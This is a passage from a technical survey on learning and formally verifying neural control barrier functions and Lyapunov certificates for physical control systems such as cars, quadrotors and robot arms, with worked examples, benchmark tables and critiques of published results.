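A common hand-made candidate limits speed in proportion to distance, h = γd − v, where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed. With γ = 1 per second, it permits 20 m/s at 20 m from the wall, but the car needs 40 m to stop from that speed. A smaller γ still fails, but at greater distances, because far enough from the wall the permitted speed γd always exceeds √(2bd), the highest speed from which brakes of strength b can stop the car in time. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues,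 2023) finds that, for essentially this system, the only valid choice is γ = 0, which forbids any motion towards the wall.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) measured how common doomed states are for a simulated race car. They sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle and tried a set of emergency manoeuvres from each. Among the states clear of the obstacle, 2.6 percent were doomed. The share was 0.34 percent below 1 m/s and 4.37 percent above 4 m/s.

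Training with sampled losses works poorly for such states. A function that is negative everywhere can have zero loss on the samples, even though its safe set is empty. Earlier methods therefore add a term that makes h nonnegative on states assumed to be safe. So and colleagues object that nobody knows which states to assume are safe. If the assumed set includes a state from which failure is unavoidable, no valid h can satisfy every term. If the set is too cautious, the filter confines the system to a small region. The ideal choice is the largest safe set in which the system can stay, but computing that set already yields a control barrier function, so training a network would be unnecessary.

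Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train h to exclude states from which no allowed input can keep the system safe. At each state on the boundary of the safe set, they compute the largest dh/dt that any allowed input can produce. Since dh/dt is linear in u and the allowed inputs form a polytope, they only need to check its corners. A counterexample search then moves states along the boundary towards the worst violation, and training changes h there. Their formula for h can shrink the permitted set but never enlarge it, and it always keeps one user-chosen state in the set. Another term in training rewards larger sets.

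The test system was a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs. One baseline was a hand-designed barrier with tuned parameters. The other was a predictive controller, which plans ahead and must end each plan in a small set already known to be invariant.

| Method | Boundary states with an adequate input | Simulated runs that stayed in the set | Volume relative to the learned set |
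|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed barrier | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 54 |
| Predictive controller | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set is 54 times as large as the learned one, but its size is little advantage because the system can escape through about a fifth of its boundary. The system can also escape through about 1 percent of the learned set's boundary, and Liu, Liu and Dolan acknowledge that they gave up formal guarantees to reach ten dimensions. Their simulated runs also end just after the system first reaches the boundary, so they test only one encounter with it, not whether the system stays safe indefinitely.

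### The safety value function

Optimal control offers a way to define the right set without guessing it. Let l(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly on the unsafe states, such as the distance to the wall. Each choice of future inputs produces a trajectory with some smallest margin. The safety value V(x) is the best that this smallest margin can be, over all allowed inputs. In discrete time, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* sets out, it satisfies the Bellman equation

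V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the best next step, whichever is smaller.

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest invariant safe set. If V(x) ≥ 0, the equation implies that l(x) ≥ 0, so the state is safe, and that some input leads to a next state where V ≥ 0 again. By induction, the system can stay in the set forever. Any other invariant safe set lies inside this one, because from each of its states some inputs keep the margin nonnegative for all time, which means that V ≥ 0 there. For the car, V is d − v²/(2b), the function derived from mechanics in the first section.

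To approximate V with a network, one samples states, computes the right-hand side with the current network, trains the network to match the result, and repeats. This is reinforcement learning with a minimum over time instead of the usual sum of rewards. A common variant learns Q(x, u), the value of applying u now and acting optimally afterwards. It can learn from recorded transitions without a formula for f, and the input with the highest Q serves as a fallback.

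Unfortunately, the equation has false solutions. Any constant below the smallest value of l satisfies it, so a network can settle on "everything is hopeless" with zero error. Repeated updates need not converge to the true V either, because the update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not pull different guesses together. The usual remedy, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Fisac and colleagues (2019), is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In its common form the equation becomes

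V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The discounted equation has a single solution, but that solution can rate unsafe states as safe. The present margin l(x) is never smaller than the minimum it is averaged with, so the discounted value is at least as high as the true one. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. A state k steps before the crash has the discounted value 1 − 2γ^k, which is positive from seven steps away for γ = 0.9 and from 69 steps away for γ = 0.99. With the discount, a positive value therefore rules out a crash only for a limited time. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) points out that a Q-function learned with a discount no longer meets the definition of a safety filter.

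### Learning from an existing policy

The maximum over inputs is the hard part of the Bellman equation, and So and colleagues found that a valid barrier does not need it. They fix any policy π that respects the input limits and learn its own worst future margin:

V^π(x) = min{ l(x), V^π(f(x, π(x))) }

Along a trajectory of π this value never falls, because the minimum runs over less and less of the future. At every state, then, at least one allowed input keeps V^π from falling, namely the one that π would choose. So V^π is a control barrier function even if π is a poor policy. (In continuous time, the proof treats V^π as differentiable, though such functions often have kinks.)

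A poor policy gives a small safe set. If π always brakes the car at half strength, V^π is d − v²/b, which requires 20 m at 10 m/s, although full braking would need only 10 m. A filter built on V^π keeps the system safe from at least every state where π was safe, whatever controller it is applied to. For this reason, So and colleagues treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its value and repeat. They have no proof that the set grows each time, but on a system like the car, it covered nearly all of the true safe set after two rounds.

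Training is close to ordinary regression. The method simulates π for a while and stores the start state, the smallest safety margin along the trajectory and the end state. It then trains the network to predict, from the start state, the lower of the stored margin and the network's own prediction for the end state. It still needs a discount to rule out constant solutions, where the network predicts the same value for every state, and it reduces this discount to zero as training proceeds.

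In their largest test, So and colleagues applied the filter to an F-16 model with 16 state variables and three inputs while an adversarial controller ordered the aircraft to dive into the ground. On the two-dimensional slice they plot, the filter saved the aircraft over a much larger region of starting states than the baselines did, including the method of Liu, Liu and Dolan. For two quadcopters that had to stay in radio range and avoid a moving obstacle (12 state variables), it left 90 percent fewer unsafe starting states than the next best method. They also flew two real drones around a walking robot. They stress that these results do not guarantee safety, because nobody verified the trained networks. *λ-Reachability* (2026) applies the same kind of policy value to humanoid robots, for which falling over counts as unsafe.

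### The safety filter, and what happens when it has no solution

Once h is available, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step:

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u_nom is the input that the supervised controller proposes, U is the set of allowed inputs and ∇h is the gradient of h. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which small onboard computers solve in milliseconds.

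The program has no solution when every allowed input violates the barrier condition. This is unavoidable at a doomed state. For the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, with h = d − v²/(2b) and α(h) = h, the condition requires braking at 6 m/s², but the brakes can provide at most 5 m/s². A badly shaped h can cause the same failure at a state that is not doomed. With h = d − v, a car 8 m from the wall at 8 m/s would have to brake at 8 m/s², although braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 6.4 m.

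Because a controller must always output something, engineers usually add a slack variable s ≥ 0, relax the condition to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − s, and add a penalty ρs² to the cost. The program then always has a solution, but, as Liu, Liu and Dolan note, it no longer guarantees safety. The relaxed program can fail even where the strict one would have worked. For example, if the car is exactly 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, only full braking keeps h at zero. If the controller proposes coasting and ρ = 1, the relaxed program minimizes a² + (10 + 2a)², which gives braking of only 4 m/s². h then falls below zero, and the car can no longer stop before the wall. Increasing ρ reduces the error but never removes it.

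Vamsi and colleagues apply slack only to the barrier conditions and keep the actuator limits as hard bounds. Their optimization problem had a solution at all 74,590 recorded control steps. The hard bounds guarantee that any solution keeps the actuators within their limits, but the slack makes the safety of the state only approximate.

Even a safety filter that always has a solution changes how the system behaves. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list endless cycles, unbounded trajectories and new resting points as side effects of filtering controllers that were stable before. For example, a robot can stop in front of an obstacle and stay there without violating its safety limits. For linear systems, Chen and colleagues tune the controller and filter together to remove such resting points.

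### Repairing a trained function, or keeping only the part that works

A trained network usually satisfies the barrier condition at most states and violates it at a few. One option is to find the violations and continue training. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train h towards a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. Every 20 epochs, a verifier divides the state space into boxes, computes guaranteed bounds on each and splits any box where it cannot decide whether the condition holds. If it still cannot decide for a box of the minimum size, the box's centre is added to the training data. The table gives their results for an inverted pendulum with two state variables and limited torque, with violations counted on a grid of a million states.

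| Method | Time | Violations | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function on a coarse grid | 5 s | 1.9% | no |
| Value function on a finer grid | 104 s | 0.0064% | no |
| Neural barrier from an assumed safe set | 585 s | 0.0013% | no |
| Same loss as below, exact solver in the loop | 5,312 s | 0.77% | failed after 100 rounds |
| Branch-and-bound in the loop | 1,214 s | 0 | yes |

The 0.0013 percent is only 13 grid points, but the system could leave the set through any one of them. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues give no areas, but the verified set is visibly larger than that of the other neural barrier and somewhat smaller than the one computed on the finer grid. They attribute part of the shortfall to a safety margin in their loss. Their largest system has four variables. When they used that barrier to filter a robot learning to navigate, the robot hit no obstacles in any training run,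 but its average reward levelled off lower than without the filter.

The alternative is to leave the network alone and keep only the part of its set that is invariant. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) does this in discrete time for a barrier B whose controller is already fixed. The method first collects boxes of safe states on which B(x₊) ≤ γB(x) provably holds for some γ ≥ 0, where x₊ is the next state. It then looks for a connected piece of {B ≤ 0} that lies entirely inside those boxes. The barrier network has a single hidden layer, so it is linear on each of many flat-sided regions. The algorithm starts in one region and moves to a neighbour only through a face where B is negative, until it has traced the whole piece.

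They also have to rule out jumps between pieces. From a state in the chosen piece, the condition guarantees that B is at most zero at the next state, but that state may lie in a different piece, perhaps outside the safe set. Even continuous dynamics can carry one whole piece onto another, because a barrier, unlike a Lyapunov function, has no target to keep the system in the same piece. Vaisi and colleagues therefore bound how far the system can move in one step and check that B is positive at every state outside the chosen piece but within that distance of it. The method may fail to find a set, but any set it returns is invariant.

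Two methods rely less on a finished network. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) builds its barrier as a union of invariant sets for a piecewise linear approximation of the dynamics, then checks each facet against the original system. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) trains no barrier. For a known model with a neural correction term, it uses interval bounds to divide the allowed inputs into a finite number of groups, so that testing one input from each group is enough.

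The resulting sets are harder to compare than they look in the published tables. In two or three dimensions, a grid computation can find the largest possible set to compare against. On a small cart-pole problem, Liu, Liu and Dolan reached 95 percent of the largest set, which they had computed separately. In ten dimensions, they could only draw 2.5 million random states and count how many fell inside their set. Rewarding larger sets during training raised the share from 0.0057 to 0.019 percent, so the larger estimate is based on fewer than 500 states. By contrast, So and colleagues count the starting states from which the filtered system survives in simulation, which measures the controller's behaviour and not the size of a proven set.

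### When the input itself takes time to change

So far the input could jump to any allowed value at once. But a steering wheel takes time to turn, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. Integral control barrier functions account for this by adding the current input to the state. The filter then sets how fast the input changes, and limits on that rate become ordinary bounds.

Vamsi and colleagues learn every part of such a filter from data: the dynamics, a nominal controller and the barrier. To label a training state, they simulate 22 emergency manoeuvres in the learned dynamics for 1.5 seconds and record the smallest clearance of the best one, as a rough estimate of the safety value. Extending the simulation beyond half a second changed no labels. They say this is because every manoeuvre has stopped the car by then, but that cannot be true of the four manoeuvres that are full-throttle swerves.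 If every manoeuvre did stop the car, the short simulation would cover all later time too, because a stopped car stays safe.

In simulated races through 200 new obstacle courses at 4 m/s, a car with six state variables crashed or left the track 12 times under its planner alone and never with the learned filter. It finished 168 courses and stalled on 20 without the filter, and finished 169 and stalled on 31 with it. A hand-derived barrier based on a simpler model of the car was unsafe 70 times. At 6 m/s the learned filter fails because the front tyres reach the limit of their grip, the computed effect of steering on the barrier changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

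Quadrotors have a similar delay. A quadrotor can push only in the direction its rotors face, so it has to turn before it can brake. Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, calculate what the usual stopping-distance barrier misses. Let φ be the angle between the present thrust and the direction of escape, v the closing speed and ω the fastest rate of turn. While φ exceeds 90 degrees, the thrust cannot slow the approach at all, and the aircraft uses up at least

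(φ − π/2) v/ω

of its remaining distance. For their simulated aircraft at 5 m/s, with the thrust pointing straight at the obstacle, this comes to 2.6 m. The braking itself takes only 0.57 m. The ordinary barrier overlooks the difference because its state contains position and velocity but not the direction of thrust, so it gives the same value to a recoverable state and a doomed one.

The escape-aware barrier, which is derived by hand and not trained, adds the previous input and subtracts the distance lost while turning. The next table compares the highest closing speed that each barrier permits 4 m from an obstacle with the highest speed from which a simulated escape succeeded.

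| Thrust misalignment | Stopping-distance barrier | Escape-aware barrier | Simulated escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 13.26 m/s | 11.66 m/s | 13.05 m/s |
| 90° | 13.26 m/s | 1.32 m/s | 8.26 m/s |
| 180° | 13.26 m/s | about 0 | 0.84 m/s |

The new barrier is very cautious at large angles, but this did little harm in simulated flight. A predictive controller using the barrier completed all 110 episodes across three scenarios in a 13-variable simulator with wind. In a separate comparison with 20 runs per scenario, the stopping-distance barrier failed in 15 percent of head-on encounters and 25 percent of flights to a goal behind the obstacle.

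The proof behind it is weaker than an invariance proof because it shows only that an escape exists from the current state, not that the controller will find an allowed input at every later step. The proof also leaves out the short time the rotors need to reduce their thrust, which can use up a few tenths of a metre. When Shi, Wen and Liu fully accounted for that time, the controller failed in 45 percent of the head-on encounters and 65 percent of those with a turning obstacle.

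## Checking a certificate at every state

Training reduces violations at the sampled states and leaves every state between them unchecked. Three ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z, are enough to hide a violation there. The function

−k[max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − a − w) + max(0, x − a − 2w)]

is zero except between a and a + 2w, where it dips to −kw. If no sample lies in that interval, adding the dip to a network leaves the training loss unchanged, however large k is.

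Narrow failures like this also occur in practice. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) trained a Lyapunov function for a two-link robot arm with four state variables. Late in training, one candidate violated the conditions in only one of its linear pieces. The finished network, which is the same size, has about 3,000 pieces. Their verifier found the bad piece in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics cards, took 53 minutes.

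Samples can prove a condition across a whole region if we know how fast the function being checked can change. Suppose the condition is g(x) ≥ 0 and g changes by at most K per unit of distance. A sample with g = s then proves the condition at every state within a distance of s/K. If g is about 0.1 everywhere and K = 10, each sample covers a radius of about 0.01. A grid over the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate needs about 20,000 samples, and a grid over the corresponding six-dimensional cube needs about 200 trillion. Practical verifiers need fewer evaluations because they use more of the network's structure.

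### One small network, four methods

Consider the network

N(x) = 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x + 0.5)

and the claim that N(x) > 0 for every x between −1 and 1. The claim is true, since the smallest value is 0.5, but there are several ways to prove it.

A satisfiability solver such as dReal takes as input the opposite claim, that some x in the range has N(x) ≤ 0. It computes interval bounds on each term over a box of x values, discards the box if the formula cannot hold there, and splits it otherwise. The output is either a proof that no such x exists or a small box where the formula holds once every inequality is loosened by a tolerance δ. The method is therefore complete only up to δ, which causes the false alarms in the counterexample loop. dReal accepts almost any formula, including those with sines and exponentials, but it struggles with deep networks because interval bounds loosen with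 every layer. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) used dReal to check that a pendulum's Lyapunov function was positive. The check took 0.06 seconds with one hidden layer and 55 seconds with two, and with three it had not finished after an hour.

Mixed-integer programming works on piecewise linear functions. Each neuron y = max(0, z), whose input lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0, gets a switch s that is either 0 or 1, and the constraints

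y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

The constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The optimizer minimizes N over x and the switches and returns the exact minimum, 0.5, so the method is complete. The problem is hard because k neurons have up to 2^k switch settings, although good solvers rule out most of them early. Dynamics that contain a sine do not fit this format, so Dai and colleagues had to approximate theirs with a network.

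Enumeration lists the linear pieces instead. N bends at −0.5 and 0, so it has three pieces on this range. N is linear on each piece, so its minimum there is at a corner, and evaluating the four corners is enough to decide the claim: N(−1) = 1, N(−0.5) = 1, N(0) = 0.5 and N(1) = 0.5. Enumeration is also complete. With more state variables the pieces become polytopes, and their number determines the running time.

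Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the network's output, layer by layer. In its simplest form, the limits are intervals. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is in [0, 1] and the second's is in [0, 1.5], so N is at least 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out negative values. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's output at a negative x with the second neuron's output at x = 1.

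Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of x. If a neuron's input z can have either sign, max(0, z) lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line az, for any slope a between 0 and 1. In the example, max(0, x + 0.5) ≤ 0.75(x + 1). With a = 0.75, max(0, x) ≥ 0.75x. Together these give

N(x) ≥ 1 + 0.75x − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.25

which proves the claim in one step. The choice of slope matters, because a = 0 would have given −0.5 again. Some verifiers therefore optimize the slopes.

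When the bounds are too loose, branch-and-bound splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. For example, neither neuron switches between 0 and 1, so the linear bounds give the exact value there, 0.5. Since the bounds tighten as the parts shrink, splitting eventually confirms any condition that holds with some margin. If the condition holds only with equality at some state, the splitting may never end. The number of parts can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

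Any method will probably take exponential time in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is zero at the target and positive elsewhere is co-NP-complete. One state that violates this condition is enough to show that a network fails, but no known method can always confirm that a network meets it in time polynomial in the network's size.

### Bounding the Lie derivative

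The remaining condition concerns dV/dt, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity f. The gradient of a network is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its neurons. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. If a neuron is on in part of a box and off elsewhere in it, the verifier has to allow any slope from 0 to 1. For N on [−1, 1], the interval bounds on the gradient are −1 and 1, but the gradient is always 0 or −1.

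The dynamics dx/dt = −x + x³ from the section on Lyapunov training show how splitting helps. Take V(x) = |x|, which is the ReLU network max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For positive x its gradient is 1, so dV/dt = −x + x³. On the box [0.5, 0.9], interval arithmetic bounds dV/dt above by −0.5 + 0.9³ = 0.229, which is inconclusive. Splitting the box at 0.7 gives upper bounds of −0.157 on the left half and 0.029 on the right. Splitting the right half again at 0.8 gives −0.188 and −0.071. The bounds on all three boxes are now negative, so V decreases throughout [0.5, 0.9].

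Linear bounds face an additional problem here, because the gradient and the velocity both vary with the state and their product is not linear. A rule known as McCormick relaxation solves it. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀ throughout a region, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀

The right side contains no product of two varying quantities. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) apply the rule between successive layers to bound the gradient, and then between the gradient and the dynamics. They replace the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error bound. Like Liu, Liu and Dolan, they only need to consider the limits of each control input.

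A faster method uses linear bounds. It divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and splits any undecided simplex along its longest edge. It can also prove that a candidate certificate is invalid. The tests covered six systems with two to four state variables, all with smooth tanh networks. On two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while linear bounds took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on an old consumer graphics card. The method also verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out.

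The slowest test took 36 minutes and examined three million simplices, although its network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Network size was therefore not the main factor in verification time. Vertovec and colleagues observe that most of the splitting of simplices occurs where the barrier or its condition is close to zero, so a certificate with more margin takes less computation to verify.

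### Exact pieces with the original dynamics

A ReLU network has a constant gradient on each linear piece, so once the pieces are known, only the dynamics remain to be bounded. Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues built for Lyapunov functions, uses this idea. Like the method of Vaisi and colleagues, it moves from piece to piece across shared faces until it finds no new ones. It works layer by layer, and because the pieces created by the first layer do not overlap, separate processor cores can subdivide them without coordinating.

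In each finished piece, Hyperlyve checks that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. For the decrease condition, it runs branch-and-bound on the original nonlinear dynamics, without the approximation that mixed-integer methods need. A slanted piece can be much smaller than the box around it, so Hyperlyve also solves a small linear program to tighten the bounds. V must have a corner at the target, since a function that is linear around the target cannot be zero there and positive on every side. Yarbrough and colleagues guarantee this corner by setting the first layer's biases to zero.

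The headline result is that Hyperlyve lists pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from its best case, a network with five inputs and 39,835 pieces, where Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and the slower of two competing tools took 1,212. The faster one took 350 seconds, so Hyperlyve's advantage over it was about 44-fold. For networks with only a few hundred pieces, Hyperlyve was slightly slower than the best alternative. The largest network tested has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 6.4 million pieces. Hyperlyve listed them in under 16 minutes, while both competing tools ran out of time after an hour.

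The next table compares times for one complete check of a valid Lyapunov function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck finished first and second in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers. Both check the whole region at once instead of piece by piece.

| System | Variables | Hidden layers | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
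| Lorenz system, non-chaotic | 3 | 24, 24 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link arm with neural controller | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143 s |
| Epidemic on a network | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 21.8 s | over 1 h | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | over 1 h | over 1 h | about 3 s |

The epidemic model has ten variables, but its equations are quadratic and its Lyapunov function has only about 107 pieces. The robot arm is a harder test. Training and checking its certificate for joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target took 53 minutes in total, close to the one-hour limit. Hyperlyve doesn't train controllers, so the arm's controller had to come from elsewhere.

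Hyperlyve is useful during training because it returns a counterexample from every piece that contains a violation. For an early candidate on the Lorenz system, all three tools found a first violation in about 2 seconds, and Hyperlyve had found 221 violations after 12 seconds.

As with earlier methods, the region of attraction that Hyperlyve proves is only the largest level set of V that fits inside the box it is given. Yarbrough and colleagues count the entire box as certified, so their claim to certify larger regions than rival methods is misleading. One of their test systems is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, on the box from −10 to 10 in both variables. From (10, 5), x₁ grows at a rate of 40, so the system immediately leaves the box and enters states where nobody has checked V. It eventually converges, but the certificate doesn't prove this. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues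 check has a similar limit. It includes no condition at the edge of the examined region, so it proves invariance only for a set that doesn't touch that edge.

### Using curvature to examine fewer boxes

Smooth networks have no linear pieces to list, but their derivatives offer another way to tighten the bounds. Let m be the centre of a box and v the vector of its half-widths. If g changes by at most K per unit of distance, then throughout the box

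g(x) ≥ g(m) − K‖v‖

If H also limits the second derivative of g in every direction, a Taylor expansion gives

g(x) ≥ g(m) − |∇g(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖²

where the bars around the gradient mean the absolute value of each entry. In the example above, V decreases on [0.5, 0.9] if g = x − x³ is positive. At the centre, g = 0.357 and its slope is −0.47, and on the box K = 1.43 and H = 5.4. The first formula gives g ≥ 0.071 and the second g ≥ 0.155, close to the true minimum of 0.171. Both succeed where plain intervals needed two splits.

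Finding K and H for a network is the hard part. Wei and colleagues build their Lyapunov functions from Lipschitz layers, whose weights are constrained so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. They derive formulas that bound the second and third derivatives of the whole network directly from its weights. The constraint makes the network less flexible, but limiting a Lyapunov function's steepness does little harm, because multiplying the function by any positive constant doesn't change what it proves.

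With n state variables and accuracy δ, the worst-case number of boxes is proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ for the first formula and only (1/δ)^(n/2) for the second. For four variables, a unit cube, K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, the limits that Wei and colleagues prove are 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes for the first formula and 1.6 × 10⁷ for the second. The decrease condition requires additional bounds because clipping the controller's output to the actuator's range introduces kinks.

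The times below are for the decrease condition, using a Lyapunov network with one hidden layer. "Failed" means the tool reported an error or produced invalid numbers.

| System | Variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues, on a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s in two runs, over 1 h in two | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Path following | 2 | 3.8 s | failed | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 107 s in one run, over 1 h in three | failed | 1.3 s |
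| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | failed | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | failed | 8.4 min |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | failed | 9.5 h |

Better bounds postpone the exponential growth but don't remove it. The time rises 38-fold from four variables to six and another 68-fold from six to eight, although the systems also differ in other ways. Deeper networks also take longer to check. The cart-pole took 78 seconds with three hidden layers instead of one.

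The program may report success even if the condition is violated by up to δ, because it can stop once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of g are within δ of each other. V still decreases despite this error if the required rate of decrease is larger than δ everywhere. The condition V > 0 has no such margin, so the same error could leave V zero or negative at some states.

### The boundary is easy and the target is hard

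In continuous time, a barrier certificate must satisfy its derivative condition only where B = 0. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and B = |x| − 0.9, the boundary consists of the two states −0.9 and 0.9. At both, dB/dt = −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so the derivative check is complete. With more variables, the verifier first has to locate the boundary by discarding every box where its bounds on B exclude zero. Checking only the boundary still saves work, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the region. This saving is not available in discrete time, where the condition covers the whole set, or for a safety filter that must have a valid input throughout the safe set, which is the condition Vertovec and colleagues check.

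A Lyapunov function, by contrast, has to decrease right up to the target. On a box [0, w], interval arithmetic gives −x + x³ an upper bound of w³, which is positive however small w is, so splitting never verifies the box that touches the target. The box [r, 2r] passes for r up to 0.25, because the upper bound there, −r + 8r³, is negative. Nineteen such boxes, each half as wide as the one before, cover the range from 0.5 to within a millionth of the target, but no finite number of them reaches the target itself.

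Verifiers therefore leave a region around the target unchecked. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a box that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction. By their account, the excluded radius is about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil, an earlier tool that checks polynomial certificates with dReal, about 10⁻² for *LyZNet*, and about 0.1, after rescaling, for the method of Li and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the constant gradients of their piecewise linear V, which leave only the dynamics to bound. The shape of V also helps. Because a piecewise linear V has a sharp corner at the target, its rate of decrease shrinks only in proportion to the distance, whereas the rate for a smooth V, which is flat there, typically shrinks with the square of the distance. At a distance of 0.001, the rates are roughly a thousandth and a millionth, respectively.

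The proof then shows only that the system ends up near the target, in a set that can be larger than the hole. If V lies between a‖x‖² and b‖x‖² and the hole has radius μ, the system may settle anywhere within μ√(b/a) of the target. For example, if the hole has radius 0.3 and b/a is 4, the proof guarantees only that the system ends up within 0.6 of the target. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.3 for the pendulum and 0.2 for path following. They allow for disturbances that never stop, which would keep the system from settling exactly at the target anyway. Yarbrough and colleagues claim full asymptotic stability, meaning convergence to the target itself, but their computation doesn't check the last millionth around it. For most machines this makes no practical difference, and a separate argument about the linearized system, like that of Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, could cover the unchecked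 region.

### A training loss that is itself the proof

These verifiers all check a network after training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues put the bounds in the training loss, so a loss of zero proves the barrier certificate valid without a separate check. Shi and colleagues had earlier trained Lyapunov functions on boxes in a similar way, but they still ran a verifier afterwards.

The enclosures are zonotopes, which are boxes that have passed through a linear map. A linear layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, so only the activation functions introduce error. For each condition, the method computes a guaranteed limit over the whole set of states concerned:

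- b_U is a lower limit on B over the unsafe states.
- b_I is an upper limit on B over the starting states.
- d_i is an upper limit on dB/dt over the i-th of several zonotopes that together cover the boundary B = 0.

With a small positive margin ε, the loss is

L = max(0, ε − b_U) + max(0, b_I) + Σᵢ max(0, d_i + ε)

No term can be negative, so if L = 0, every term is zero. B is then at least ε on the unsafe states and at most zero on the starting states, and dB/dt is at most −ε on the boundary. These are the conditions for a barrier certificate. A valid B can still have a loss above zero if the enclosures are loose.

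The boundary moves whenever training changes the weights, so the method has to enclose it again after every training step. It splits the state space, bounds B on each part and discards any region where B cannot be zero. A backward pass through the network then encloses the gradient of B, and multiplying that enclosure by an enclosure of the dynamics gives the limits d_i.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine variables, starting each from ten random initializations. Every run produced a valid certificate, in 0.5 to 19 seconds on average. Fossil, which alternates between training and checking, was faster on four systems and failed in some runs on three.

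| Test system | Variables | Barrier network | Set-based training | Fossil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | two hidden layers of 5 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Darboux | 2 | one hidden layer of 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90% success) |
| Lyapunov | 3 | one hidden layer of 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Peruffo | 8 | linear | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80% success) |
| Ratschan | 9 | linear | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

For every system with four or more variables, the network was a single linear layer, so B is w·x + c, its boundary is a plane and its gradient is constant. These runs show that the method scales when a plane can separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, but they provide little evidence about curved barriers in many dimensions. On the four-variable Peruffo system, adding one or two hidden layers cut the success rate from 100 percent to between 30 and 90 percent, depending on the settings.

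### Real numbers and rounded ones

The theorems behind all these methods treat weights and states as real numbers, but computers round them to about 7 digits in single precision or 16 in double. A proof about a formula may therefore not hold for the program that computes it. For example, the function max(0, x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ equals x for every positive x, so it is positive there. In single precision, however, the numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so for any x between 0 and 1 the sum rounds to 2²⁴ and the program outputs 0.

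Trained networks rarely contain such extreme weights, but the same cancellation happens near a Lyapunov target. Many designs compute V as φ(x) − φ(x*), the difference between a network's output at the current state and at the target. If both outputs are close to 1, single-precision rounding can change their difference by about 10⁻⁷. A true V of 10⁻⁶ can then be off by around 10 percent, and a true V of 10⁻⁸ may be computed as zero or negative.

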